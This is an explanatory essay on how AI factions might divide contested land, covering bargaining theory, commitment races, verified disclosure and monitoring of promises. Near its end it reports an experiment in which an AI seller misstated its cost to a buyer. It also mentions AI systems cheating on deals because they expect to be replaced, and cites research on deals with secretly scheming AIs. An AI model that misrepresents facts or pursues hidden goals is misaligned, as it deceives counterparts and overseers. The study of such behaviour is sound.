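If A's discount factor is 0.99, B's is 0.9 and A makes the first offer, A gets 0.1/0.109, or about 92% of the basin. Most of A's advantage comes from being more patient, since A would still get about 91% if B made the first offer. If both had a discount factor of 0.99, the first to propose would get just over 50%, close to Nash's result.

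Patience here means how little a side loses by waiting. A faction that expects a rival to overtake it, or whose developers plan to replace its AI systems next year, may lose a lot by waiting even if it has no inherent preference for getting its gains sooner. In Rubinstein's model, the sides know each other's discount factors, so they agree on the first offer. If they had to guess, they could waste rounds testing each other. The model also assumes that a side will accept any offer that beats waiting. A faction that can bind itself to reject such offers may get better terms.

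### When the sides follow different rules

Suppose A's developers trained A to follow Nash's rule and B's developers trained B to follow the egalitarian rule. A insists on half the basin and B insists on two thirds. Their claims add up to seven sixths of the basin, so they reach no deal and both get zero. Each asked for what it considered fair, and either proposal would have left both much better off than a war.

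Two sides may apply different principles when choosing among deals that would all benefit both, which Stastny and colleagues call *normative disagreement*. This can't arise if both want the same outcome. It also needn't arise if their positions are interchangeable, because every impartial rule will then accept a fair coin toss between their preferred deals. In less symmetrical cases, impartial rules can still exclude some demands. For example, if one deal gives the two sides payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11, no impartial rule favours the second deal. But the sides may still have several reasonable rules to choose from.

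To test the problem, the researchers trained simple agents separately and then paired them. In one game, the agents scored only if they chose the same option. One option paid 4 to one agent and 1 to the other, which gave the higher total, while the other option paid 2 to each. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, which have one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same fairness rule, and much worse if they followed different rules. In a game about collecting coins, some agents punished a partner for trying to follow a different impartial rule, because they treated it as cheating.

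The researchers then gave agents a list of acceptable rules and let them switch when a partner seemed to be following a different one. Cooperation failed only when the two lists had no rule in common. But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If B accepts either half or two thirds of the basin while A insists on half, they settle on half each, so a side can gain by shortening its list. The agents were small, knew each other's payoffs, and chose from a few rules the researchers had supplied. Factions that can't inspect one another would have more trouble telling a different idea of fairness from greed.

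### The race to commit first

Incompatible demands can also come from calculation. Suppose A and B must commit to their demands at the same time, A to a third or half of the basin and B to half or two thirds, and both get nothing if the demands exceed the whole. A is sure to get a third if it asks for a third, but it should demand half if it thinks the chance of B demanding two thirds is below one third. B is sure to get half if it asks for half, but it should demand two thirds if it thinks A is more than 75% likely to ask for a third. Both can hold these beliefs, and then both get nothing.

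A side that commits first, in full view of the other, avoids this gamble. If A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 99% of the basin, B must choose between 1% and nothing, so it does better to accept 1%. B would have the same advantage if it committed first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions therefore have a reason to commit as early as possible, before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other.

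Which side commits "first" here depends on who knows about whose commitment, and clock time matters only because it affects this. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. A and B could be in this position after the survey that halved the land fit for trees, because Nash's solution would give A half the basin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only a third.

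Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that they may not be as rare among AIs, because an AGI could bind itself by changing its own code, could make the commitment easier to believe, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that this is a big problem. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a delay in checking each other's commitments is enough to cause a clash, because two AIs can both lock their successors into incompatible demands before either can see what the other has done.

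One possible defence is an *updateless* policy, under which an agent acts as it would have chosen to act before it learned anything that weakened its bargaining position. This agent need not hurry, because a rival gains nothing by committing first. But DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that two agents who both ignore each other's demands are again choosing simultaneously. A 2025 proposal, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, ran into the same problem. It relied on each AI committing before it had simulated the other. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to preventing small overlaps between demands from escalating into disaster.

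Moderate demands reduce the damage, because they leave the other side room to back down. Suppose B would lose 0.05 in reputation by giving way after a public commitment. B could still gain by accepting half the basin, which is worth 0.5 to it. If A leaves B only 4%, B does better by fighting.

### Accepting unfair terms some of the time

*How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them* (Samin, 2024) sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's rule of accepting unfair terms just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by demanding them. If B always accepted such terms, A would have a reason to demand them, but if B always refused, both would get nothing even when A honestly disagreed about what is fair.

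B thinks that A should get 2/3, but A insists on a deal that gives A 1 and B 1/2. If B accepts with probability *q*, A's expected utility is *q*. B therefore sets *q* just below 2/3, so that A does slightly worse by insisting than by taking B's terms. B expects about 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, compared with nothing if it always refused. In general, B sets *q* just below the ratio of the gain it considers fair for A to the gain A demands, both measured from the disagreement point. B can calculate this ratio without comparing A's utility with its own, although its egalitarian idea of fairness did require that comparison.

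The rule loses little when the dispute is small. If $5 out of $10 is fair, a player offered $4 accepts with a probability just under 5/6. When conflict would be disastrous, a player following the rule accepts almost every time. In Samin's version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight at each other, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash. The fair payoff is 2, so the other driver should swerve about 97% of the time. That leaves a 3% chance of a crash, which between armed factions could mean a war that ruins both.

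The calculation assumes that a refusal ends the talks. Suppose instead that A can ask for half the basin and, if B refuses, come back and offer B's own terms. A then gets 1 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 otherwise. That averages 8/9, which is more than the 2/3 A would get by accepting B's terms at the start. B could rule out any later deal, but then it couldn't respond if A had new information, such as a failed attempt to manage without an agreement. Samin suggests making counteroffers until the other side reaches its final offer, and only then accepting or refusing at random. B would still have to recognise which offer was final.

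B also needs to know how much A gains from each deal. Samin advises a side that knows nothing about the other's payoffs to refuse, which brings back the risk of deadlock. The rule also discourages A only if A expects B to follow it. If A thinks nine in ten factions simply give in, it expects about 0.97 from insisting, so it will insist. DiGiovanni argues that the rule would solve the problem only if nearly all powerful agents adopted it or chose their own demands in response to it. B has chosen a policy that doesn't bend to A's demand, and A may reason the same way. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he doesn't think this argument shows that they will.

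An earlier version of the idea involves no randomness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that a side accept a worse deal than the one it considers fair only if the deal is also worse for the other side. The two sides can then make a series of concessions, each slightly worse for both, until they meet. In the basin they would meet just below (2/3, 1/2), where each side gets almost what the other thinks it deserves. A has a third of the land, B has half, and the remaining sixth lies idle. This is still far better than war, and it gives B more than random acceptance would.

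Once they have stopped there, both will want to use the idle sixth. If A expects to get part of it later, holding out becomes more attractive. DiGiovanni also objects that if A is confident that B would otherwise back down, A may refuse to use the procedure at all, because B will make bolder demands once a clash is less dangerous. B could promise not to raise its demand, but A would have to verify what B would have asked for without the procedure.

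### Falling back to another round

Another remedy is the conditional commitment that Clifton suggests, which turns a clash of demands into a further round of bargaining. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a version in which computer programs act for two sides and can read each other's code. Each program first works out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep their original demands.

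A side might refuse to renegotiate for fear of weakening its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, if the sides don't expect punishment for being willing to renegotiate, each can safely accept any improvement up to the point where each side gets its lowest payoff from any efficient deal. In their example, two AI assistants are choosing among three meeting slots worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to them, and failing to meet is worth nothing. Each assistant gets at least 1 from either efficient slot, so they can fall back on the third slot without either risking a worse deal.

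In the basin, this guarantee doesn't help. The efficient deals range from all the land for A to all the land for B, so each side's lowest efficient payoff is zero, the same as from a war. The guarantee would help more if they were also negotiating over the sunny desert that only B can use and the cloudy valley that only A can use. Every efficient deal gives the desert to B and the valley to A, so the fallback would preserve those gains even if they fought over the basin. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that it is always possible for agents to do no better than this point, even with repeated rounds of renegotiation.

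A generous fallback can encourage larger demands. Suppose a fair coin decides between the two demands whenever they clash. If A demanded half the basin, it would expect 5/6, more than the 2/3 it would get by giving in. If it demanded the whole basin, it would expect 4/3. The sides can remove this incentive by agreeing beforehand on a fallback division that doesn't depend on their demands, but this reopens the original dispute with less at stake. A waiting period before commitments take effect would let A and B discover a clash while they could still withdraw, though each might then try to be the last to back down.

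### Three or more factions

With three factions, a division can fail even if all of them agree on what is fair. Suppose C arrives in the basin, and any two factions can overpower the third without losses and take all the land. If the three split the land equally, A and B can do better by expelling C and taking half each. C can then offer B two thirds to change sides, leaving A with nothing. A can then offer C half to abandon B, and so on.

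Every other division has the same problem. A pair has no reason to attack only if its two members already hold the whole basin. If that were true of all three pairs, their holdings would add up to three times the basin. But each faction belongs to two pairs, so the sum is always twice the basin. In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for its own members, and here it is empty. Nash's rule extended to three sides would give each faction a third, but it is based only on what happens if all three fail to agree, not on what two could do together.

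A weak faction can have as much bargaining power as a strong one. If factions A and B each have 45% of the military strength, C has 10%, and a majority always wins, then any two can beat the third. A and B each need a partner to win, and C is as useful to either of them as the other strong faction is.

Even without a stable division, factions may keep an alliance rather than fight constantly, because changing partners takes time or because a betrayed partner might retaliate. But a promise between two allies has to withstand better offers from the third faction. If A and B could bind themselves permanently, for instance by merging their goals in a joint successor, they would end the cycle and leave C worse off. Each faction would therefore want to join the first such pair, which creates another commitment race.

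Outside rules can help by reducing what attackers gain. If an attack destroys a fraction *w* of the basin, two attackers can share only 1 − *w*. They have no reason to attack if they already hold at least that much, so a division is stable if no faction's share exceeds *w*. Equal thirds are stable if an attack destroys at least a third of the land, but if one faction holds half, an attack must destroy at least half. A penalty of the same size would have the same effect without destroying any land, as long as someone could collect it. With five factions, any three of which can overpower the other two, equal shares are stable only if the loss is at least two fifths.

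Voting rules change who can upset a division. If all three factions must approve any change, each can veto its own expulsion, and every existing division is stable. But each can also block a change that would benefit everyone and demand something in return for its consent. A rule that fixes who makes proposals and limits the number of rounds would stop the endless counteroffers, but it would favour whoever gets to propose. These rules all need an enforcer that two factions together can't defeat, or an attacking pair can ignore them.

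## Decide what each side must reveal

The rules for dividing the basin assume that A and B know what each would get from a war. In practice, only B knows how good its drones are and how much damage it would put up with, so A has to guess what B will accept.

### Why a tough offer can be worth the risk

Suppose B is either weak, with a 40% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 70% chance. Each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the basin by fighting, as before. A weak B will accept any share of at least 0.3, while a strong B needs at least 0.6. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses, they fight. The table shows what A gets.

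| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 (B accepts) | 0.2 (war) |
| 0.6 | 0.4 (B accepts) | 0.4 (B accepts) |

If *q* is the probability that B is strong, the low offer gives A 0.7 − 0.5*q* on average, while the high offer guarantees it 0.4. A therefore does better on average with the low offer whenever *q* is below 0.6. At *q* = 0.5, the low offer gives A an average of 0.45 but has a 50% chance of starting a war.

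DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the general condition, using an example adapted from a model of war by Slantchev and Tarar. If a strong B wins with probability *p*_S, a weak B wins with probability *p*_W, and war costs the two sides *c* and *d*, the low offer pays when

*q* < (*p*_S − *p*_W)/(*p*_S − *p*_W + *c* + *d*)

A is more cautious when war would cause greater losses. If each side's losses doubled to 0.2, A would gamble only if *q* were below about 0.43. A wider gap between a strong and a weak B makes A more willing to gamble, because A gains more if B turns out to be weak.

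A faces the same choice if it knows B's strength but not B's resolve, which is how little B minds the losses of war. With a 40% chance of winning, B would accept 0.1 of the basin if it counted those losses as 0.3, but would insist on 0.35 if it counted them as only 0.05.

Each side gains by overstating its strength and resolve. A weak B would get 0.6 instead of 0.3 if A believed it was strong, so it will claim to be strong. A has the same incentive to exaggerate, because B will settle for less if it thinks A is strong. Neither side can trust the other's claims, so a strong B that tells the truth may still end up at war.

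The sides can't always solve this by agreeing on a division in advance. If an agreement relies on B's word and guarantees peace, B's payoff depends only on its share, so a weak B will say whatever earns the larger share. The agreement must therefore give the same share to a weak B and a strong B, and a strong B needs at least 0.6, which leaves A with at most 0.4. A would expect 0.5 − 0.3*q* from attacking at once, which is more than 0.4 if *q* is below one third. So when A is fairly confident that B is weak, no agreement that relies on B's word can rule out war.

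### The limit on honest bargaining

Economists have found a similar limit in ordinary trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can ensure that a buyer and a seller trade exactly when trade would benefit both, if these conditions hold:

- The seller owns one indivisible item, and both sides value money equally at every level of wealth, so neither is averse to risk.
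- Each side knows only its own value for the item. The two values are independent draws from continuous ranges, which both sides know.
- The ranges overlap, so trade might or might not benefit both.
- Each side can walk away once it knows its own value, and no outsider adds money.

The theorem covers procedures with any number of rounds, and procedures with a mediator.

Suppose B owns a pumping station worth *c* to B and *v* to A. In the standard example, each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A values the station more than B does half the time, and the average difference in those cases is 1/3. If A and B made every beneficial trade, together they would gain 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 on average.

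This is out of reach because keeping both sides honest would require more gains than the trades create. Suppose all beneficial trades happened. If A's value were *v*, it would trade with probability *v*, the chance that B's value is lower. If A's value were slightly higher, it could still pretend that its value was *v*, so A's expected gain must rise at the rate *v* to keep it honest. Starting from zero, that gain reaches *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of *v*. By the same reasoning, B must also gain at least 1/6. Honesty would therefore require total gains of 1/3, twice what the trades create.

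Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The difference *g* = *v* − *c* has probability density 1 − *g* when it is positive, so the average gain is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 1/4 to 1. This is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 they would gain on average by trading whenever *v* exceeds *c*.

A simple procedure can reach this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if A's bid is at least as high as B's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson described in 1983, A bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and B asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If the station is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, A bids about 0.48 and B asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both.

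Losing 16% of the gains may be tolerable in a market, where a failed deal leaves both sides with what they had, but it is much worse if a failed deal leads to war. The loss disappears if the ranges of values the two sides might hold don't overlap. If everyone knew that A valued the station at 0.6 or more and B at 0.4 or less, both would always accept a fixed price of 0.5.

### When silence gives a secret away

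Suppose B can refuse to let A's inspectors test its drones, but can't fake the result of a test. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that the ability to prove private information can be enough to make its holder reveal all of it, a process known as unravelling. As *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises their argument for firms, rational consumers assume the worst about a product if its maker won't disclose its quality, so makers disclose it.

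For example, suppose B's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%, and the sides have agreed that B's share will match this chance. If B refused the test whatever its chance, A would offer the average, 55%. A B with a 60% or 70% chance would do better by taking the test. A would then know that a B that refuses has a 40% or 50% chance, and would offer it 45%. Now a B with a 50% chance would also prefer the test. Only a B with a 40% chance would still refuse, so refusing would reveal its chance as clearly as the test.

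Unravelling can stop if A isn't sure that B can prove its strength, because an honest B might then be silent too. It can also stop if proof takes a lot of resources. Unravelling also requires A to assume the worst when B is silent. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* warns that AI designers may attract users with flattery and signs of trustworthiness instead of verifiable information. If people accept these substitutes, a designer loses little by withholding proof.

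B must also gain something from honesty. If A can make a final offer after the inspection, it will offer a strong B exactly 0.6, which is no better for B than a war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which one side would use full information to take all the gains. It finds that, in some equilibria, a side with evidence is worse off than if it had no way to disclose anything. B should therefore agree with A on how to share the gains before it lets the inspectors in.

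The most serious obstacle for factions is that evidence of strength can also expose a weakness. Suppose B has a hidden control centre at the north or south end of the basin. If A launched a surprise attack on the right end, A would gain 0.05 and B would lose 0.15. If A attacked the wrong end, A would lose 0.08. A won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.015 on average. But inspectors who measured B's strength would also find the control centre. Even if A then gave a strong B 0.7 of the basin, an attack would leave B with 0.55, less than the 0.6 it expects from war. A strong B therefore refuses the inspection. A can't treat the refusal as proof of weakness, so it may still make the low offer and end up at war.

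DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that helps explain the difference. Full unravelling is guaranteed if there are no circles of pretence. Every B would like to pass for a stronger one, which creates no circle. But a B with its centre in the north would like A to think its centre is in the south, and a B with its centre in the south would like A to think the opposite. This creates a circle, so A has no single worst case to infer from silence.

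### Disclosure on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for B to reveal its secrets only to a side that has already bound itself not to misuse them.

1. Before either side shows anything, each adopts a binding rule, called a commitment device. The device determines how the side will act and whether it will disclose its secrets, and both can depend on the other side's device.
2. A's device commits it to giving B a share equal to B's proven chance of winning, and to leaving the control centre alone.
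3. B's device checks A's. If A has made both commitments, B admits A's inspectors. Otherwise, B shows them nothing and fights.
4. The inspectors learn B's strength and the location of the centre. A then gives B 0.7 if it is strong or 0.4 if it is weak, and does not attack.

A strong B gets 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it would expect from war, and A gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. A weak B can't claim the larger share because the inspectors would discover that it is weak. Clifton describes a version in which the sides hold a lottery, and B's chance of winning it equals its proven chance of winning a war. This would suit a prize they can't divide.

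DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, proved that devices can make an outcome an equilibrium, for any number of players, if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to bring it about together, and each player, knowing only its own secrets, must expect at least as much from it as it could secure if all the others did their worst to it. If one player changes its device, the others withhold their secrets from it, share them among themselves, and use the harshest punishment available. The player can't gain from the change, because the agreed outcome already gives it at least as much as it could get under that punishment. Some outcomes that meet both conditions are efficient, so an efficient equilibrium exists.

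This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, who assumed that the sides could report their values but not prove them. If A and B first committed to trade at the midpoint of their proven values, they could make every beneficial trade and collect the full 1/6.

The sides may not choose an efficient equilibrium even if one exists. Suppose A thinks there is only a 20% chance that B is strong. A expects 0.6 from making the low offer but only 0.54 from the deal above, because that deal gives more to a weak B. A accepts the deal only because B's device would otherwise start a war, which would leave A with 0.44 on average. B is relying on a threat, and A might respond with another. They could avoid these threats by agreeing to give a weak B 0.3 and a strong B 0.7. A would then expect 0.62, a strong B would do better than in a war, and a weak B would get the same as from A's low offer. A designer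 should look for terms like these, which each side would accept without being threatened.

Conditional disclosure can also reduce what both sides spend on a contest. In an example DiGiovanni and Clifton take from Kovenock, Morath and Münster, two firms bid for a prize, and both pay their bids though only the higher bidder wins. Arms races have a similar structure. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses how much it values the prize, and a firm with value *s* expects to gain *s*²/2. If a binding deal had them disclose their values and let the firm with the higher value win with a tiny bid, each would expect to gain almost *s*², about twice as much.

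If B could prove its strength without revealing the control centre, ordinary unravelling would be enough and B would not need conditional disclosure. Such selective disclosure may be hard for AI systems. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of an AI that has to share its source code or all the parameters of its neural network. If the network has no cleanly separated parts, revealing the AI's intentions could also reveal how to exploit it.

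### What the sides must be able to verify

The theorem assumes that players can withhold information but can't fake it, that they can read each other's devices, and that the devices are binding. In the basin, A has to know that the drones its inspectors test are the ones B would use, and B has to know that A can't attack the control centre later. If A could break its promise after the inspection, B would have revealed its secret without gaining any protection from attack.

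For AI systems, showing the device is risky. B has to prove that the code it shares controls its behaviour, and A may be able to read B's secrets from that code before agreeing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the AIs could inspect each other inside a secure box, where they can't affect anything outside it. The copies would report only what the devices allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. The factions wouldn't need a trusted mediator, but both would have to be satisfied that the box had no leaks.

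*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different commitment systems may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that human institutions and the AI systems of the time lacked the transparency and commitment abilities that the theorem requires, and that separately trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. They treat the result as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party.

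### What AI agents do with more information

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how information affects bargaining between AI agents. They told ten models to maximise their own gains, and usually paired copies of the same model. Depending on the test, the agents knew only their own values, also had partial information about the other side, or knew everyone's exact values. In resource trade, partial information meant knowing which resource the other agent preferred. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, it meant knowing how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. The table shows what share of the maximum total gains the agents achieved.

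| Setting | Model | Partial information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Resource trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Resource trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Resource trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

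Revealing exact values helped some agents find better exchanges, but others used the information to demand more. When the replying agent had more room to profit at the other's expense, revealing exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's gain in that role by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total gain and lowered its partner's by 22.5. With ten resources instead of two, good exchanges were harder to find, and revealing exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

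In the auctions, nine of the ten models did worse when both sides knew each other's exact values. Sellers raised their asking prices further above their costs and most buyers offered less, so profitable trades failed. These failures are closer to the problem of incompatible demands than to the private-information problem Myerson and Satterthwaite studied. Removing private information won't prevent failed deals if the agents respond by demanding more.

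The agents also bargained over the price of a single item. With up to six messages, revealing exact values raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% but made its deals much less equal. As the seller, it got 98.7% of the gains when it made the opening offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

In one conversation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had calculated in its private reasoning that the offer would bring a profit of 2.6. In its own reasoning, the buyer took the claim as evidence that the cost was probably above 25. The buyer went up to 26, the seller refused, and both lost a profitable trade. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this example doesn't establish an intent to deceive or show that the claim changed the buyer's behaviour. The example does match the incentive to misrepresent that the theory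 predicts.

The researchers also tried using a third copy of the model as a mediator, with instructions to maximise total gains. Given exact values, it made proposals that came close to the maximum, while agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better with partial information. Two factions might therefore do better by giving sensitive facts to a neutral system than to each other, if they could find one they both trusted.

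These agents had opposed interests, but the experimenters gave them accurate information, so no agent had to prove anything or decide whether to accept an inspection. When a deal failed, the agents lost only the gains from trade, whereas factions might go to war. The results are better evidence about how agents use facts than about how they prove or inspect them. They are also a reason to test the particular models involved before choosing how much to disclose.

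Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether agents bid truthfully when that is their best strategy. Three bidders who valued an item differently submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder can't lower its price by understating its value, and may lose the item by trying. In 30 trials, Llama 4 Scout's winning bid always equaled its true value of 90. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B won with bids between 75 and 100, and only one of its 30 winning bids equaled its true value. Both models still gave the item to the bidder who valued it most in every trial, so the outcomes alone would not have revealed the difference.

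Truthful bids in the auction are weak evidence that the same model would be honest about its military strength. Two factions negotiating over the basin have no auctioneer to set the price and collect the payment. The auction also avoids the limit on honest trade because the seller has no hidden value to misreport.

In another task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods that they valued differently. Total value is highest when each agent gets all of the good it prefers, and splitting both goods evenly produces 75% of that maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao tested a structured protocol with and without a verification layer that checked each message against the rules before passing it on. They ran 30 trials for each model and condition.

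| Model | Average without checks | Average with checks | Standard deviation without checks | Standard deviation with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 78.2% | 15.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.5% | 82.8% | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |

The checks made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but barely changed the averages. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and a third task, with three agents, produced no usable results. The verification layer could catch a message sent out of turn or an offer of more units than existed, but it could not check an agent's private values. A faction that followed the protocol could therefore still lie about its strength.

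## Secure promises that cannot be inspected

A and B have agreed to keep weapons out of the basin. Neither can read the other's AI to find out whether it intends to comply, and each sees only part of what the other does. For example, A's sensors pick up drones over the river but not drones in underground hangars. Each round has the same payoffs as the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 2 each if both keep the promise, 1 each if both arm, and, if only one arms, 3 for that side and 0 for the other.

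### Repeated dealing

If A and B deal only once, both will arm. If they are likely to deal again, a side that arms today risks losing the other's cooperation later. Let δ be the chance that each round is followed by another. Both sides keep the promise until one notices a breach, and then both arm in every later round, a policy game theorists call a *grim trigger*. Assume that each side notices a breach with probability *q* and never raises a false alarm. Also assume that a side can't tell from its own payoffs that the other has cheated, perhaps because secret weapons do no harm until much later.

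By cheating once, B gains 3 − 2 = 1. If A notices, B gets 1 instead of 2 in each later round. On average there will be δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) later rounds, so B expects to lose *q*δ/(1 − δ). B keeps its promise if this loss is at least 1, which gives

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*)

The same condition stops B from cheating several times in a row, because B faces the same choice in each round.

| Chance of noticing a breach (*q*) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds at that δ |
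|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |

A longer relationship can therefore make up for poor monitoring, but the sides must not know when it will end. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of getting selfish players to cooperate, treats this as crucial. If both sides knew which round was last, they would arm in that round because nothing follows it. They would then have no cooperation to lose by arming in the round before, so they would arm in that round too, and so on back to the start. Even without a known end, constant arming remains an equilibrium, because each side will arm if it expects the other to arm whatever happens.

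Repeated dealing also works badly when a single breach brings a very large gain. If cheating gained B *g* instead of 1, δ would have to be at least *g*/(*g* + *q*), or about 0.97 when *g* = 9 and *q* = 0.25. If a surprise attack destroyed A, A could not punish B in a later round. A designer can try to keep the gain from a breach small, for instance by banning bases within striking distance of the other side's control centres.

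### False alarms

A's sensors might misidentify B's cargo drones as bombers. If this happened in one round in 20, a grim trigger would end cooperation after an average of 20 rounds, even though neither side had cheated.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so it cannot tell whether the price fell because another firm produced too much or because demand was weak. In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

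With a suitable trigger price and a long enough punishment, no firm ever cheats. Price wars still break out when demand is weak. Every firm knows weak demand is the cause, but they all take part because ignoring low prices would give each firm a reason to overproduce. During a price war, no firm can gain by departing from ordinary competition on its own, so the punishment is credible. An occasional period of rearmament in the basin might likewise be part of a working treaty rather than a sign that it had failed.

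Temporary punishments deter less than permanent ones. Even with perfect detection, one round of rearmament is too short, because B gains 1 now and loses only 1 in a later round that may not happen. With *q* = 0.25, δ = 0.9 and no false alarms, the punishment has to last at least six rounds. False alarms weaken deterrence further, because B risks punishment even when it is honest, so cheating adds less to that risk. If A's alarm goes off in 25% of rounds with a breach and 20% of rounds without one, cheating raises B's risk of punishment by only five percentage points.

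Green and Porter note that a cartel can do better by restricting output less than a monopoly would, because its members then gain less by cheating and it needs fewer and shorter price wars. A and B could similarly allow each other a few defensive weapons. They could also choose rules that make breaches obvious. Firms that divide a market by region can quickly detect a rival selling in their territory, and a ban on all drones east of the river would be easier to monitor than a limit on how many drones each side owns. The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they start and end each price war together. A and B would need a shared signal too, such as readings from jointly run sensors. Otherwise, one side might begin a punishment that the other mistook for an unprovoked breach.

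### Reputation among parties that can change identity

A faction with many partners can lose more than one of them by cheating. If C and D refuse to deal with anyone who has cheated A, B may keep its word to A even if A and B will never meet again. Tewolde and colleagues explain that this requires factions to see enough of each other's past conduct and to expect further dealings with somebody.

The other factions also need a reason to punish B. C would lose a profitable deal by boycotting B, so C would prefer to leave the boycott to D. The others could punish C for continuing to deal with B, but they would need to know whom C was dealing with in each case. If a record lists only refusals to cooperate, a faction that boycotts cheats looks like a cheat itself.

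Reputation works only if the party that earned it is the one that will act next. This is often uncertain with AI systems because their operators can rename, copy, retrain or replace them.

An agent that can change its name without penalty loses nothing by ruining its reputation. Others can require newcomers to pay a deposit or accept poor terms at first, although this also burdens honest newcomers. When *q* = 0.25, deterring a breach that gains 1 requires that the agent lose at least 4 by starting again under a new name. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure on which safeguards depend. It also describes open environments where agents from different organisations meet without a central authority. Large factions are easier to identify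 than single agents because a new name doesn't hide their land and data centres. Others can therefore keep a record of how whoever controls these assets has behaved, and hold that faction responsible for all its AI systems.

This also helps when B acts through copies of itself. B could build a good record through thousands of honest copies and then cheat through one with different instructions. If B as a whole bears the penalty, it gains nothing by blaming that copy.

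Retraining and replacement are harder to handle. Suppose there is a 90% chance that A and B will deal again next month, and a 15% chance that B's developers will replace its AI with one that has other goals. If B's present AI doesn't care what its replacement achieves, its chance of benefiting from another round is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. This is below the 0.8 needed to deter cheating when A notices one breach in four, so B's AI will cheat.

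Some copies may not know about a promise another copy made. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses this problem for deals between people and AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. It suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts, or training the model on documents about the deal. The second method would probably work better in practice. An AI may also pursue different goals in different contexts, and then knowing about the deal is not enough to make every copy keep it.

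### Small steps

The sides can also reduce the temptation to cheat by splitting an exchange into stages. Suppose each side has ten plots to hand over, each worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other side. If they swap all ten at once, a side that takes the other's plots without handing over its own keeps plots worth 10 to it. If they swap one plot each at a time, the cheater keeps only one plot, worth 1, that it should have handed over before the other side stops trading.

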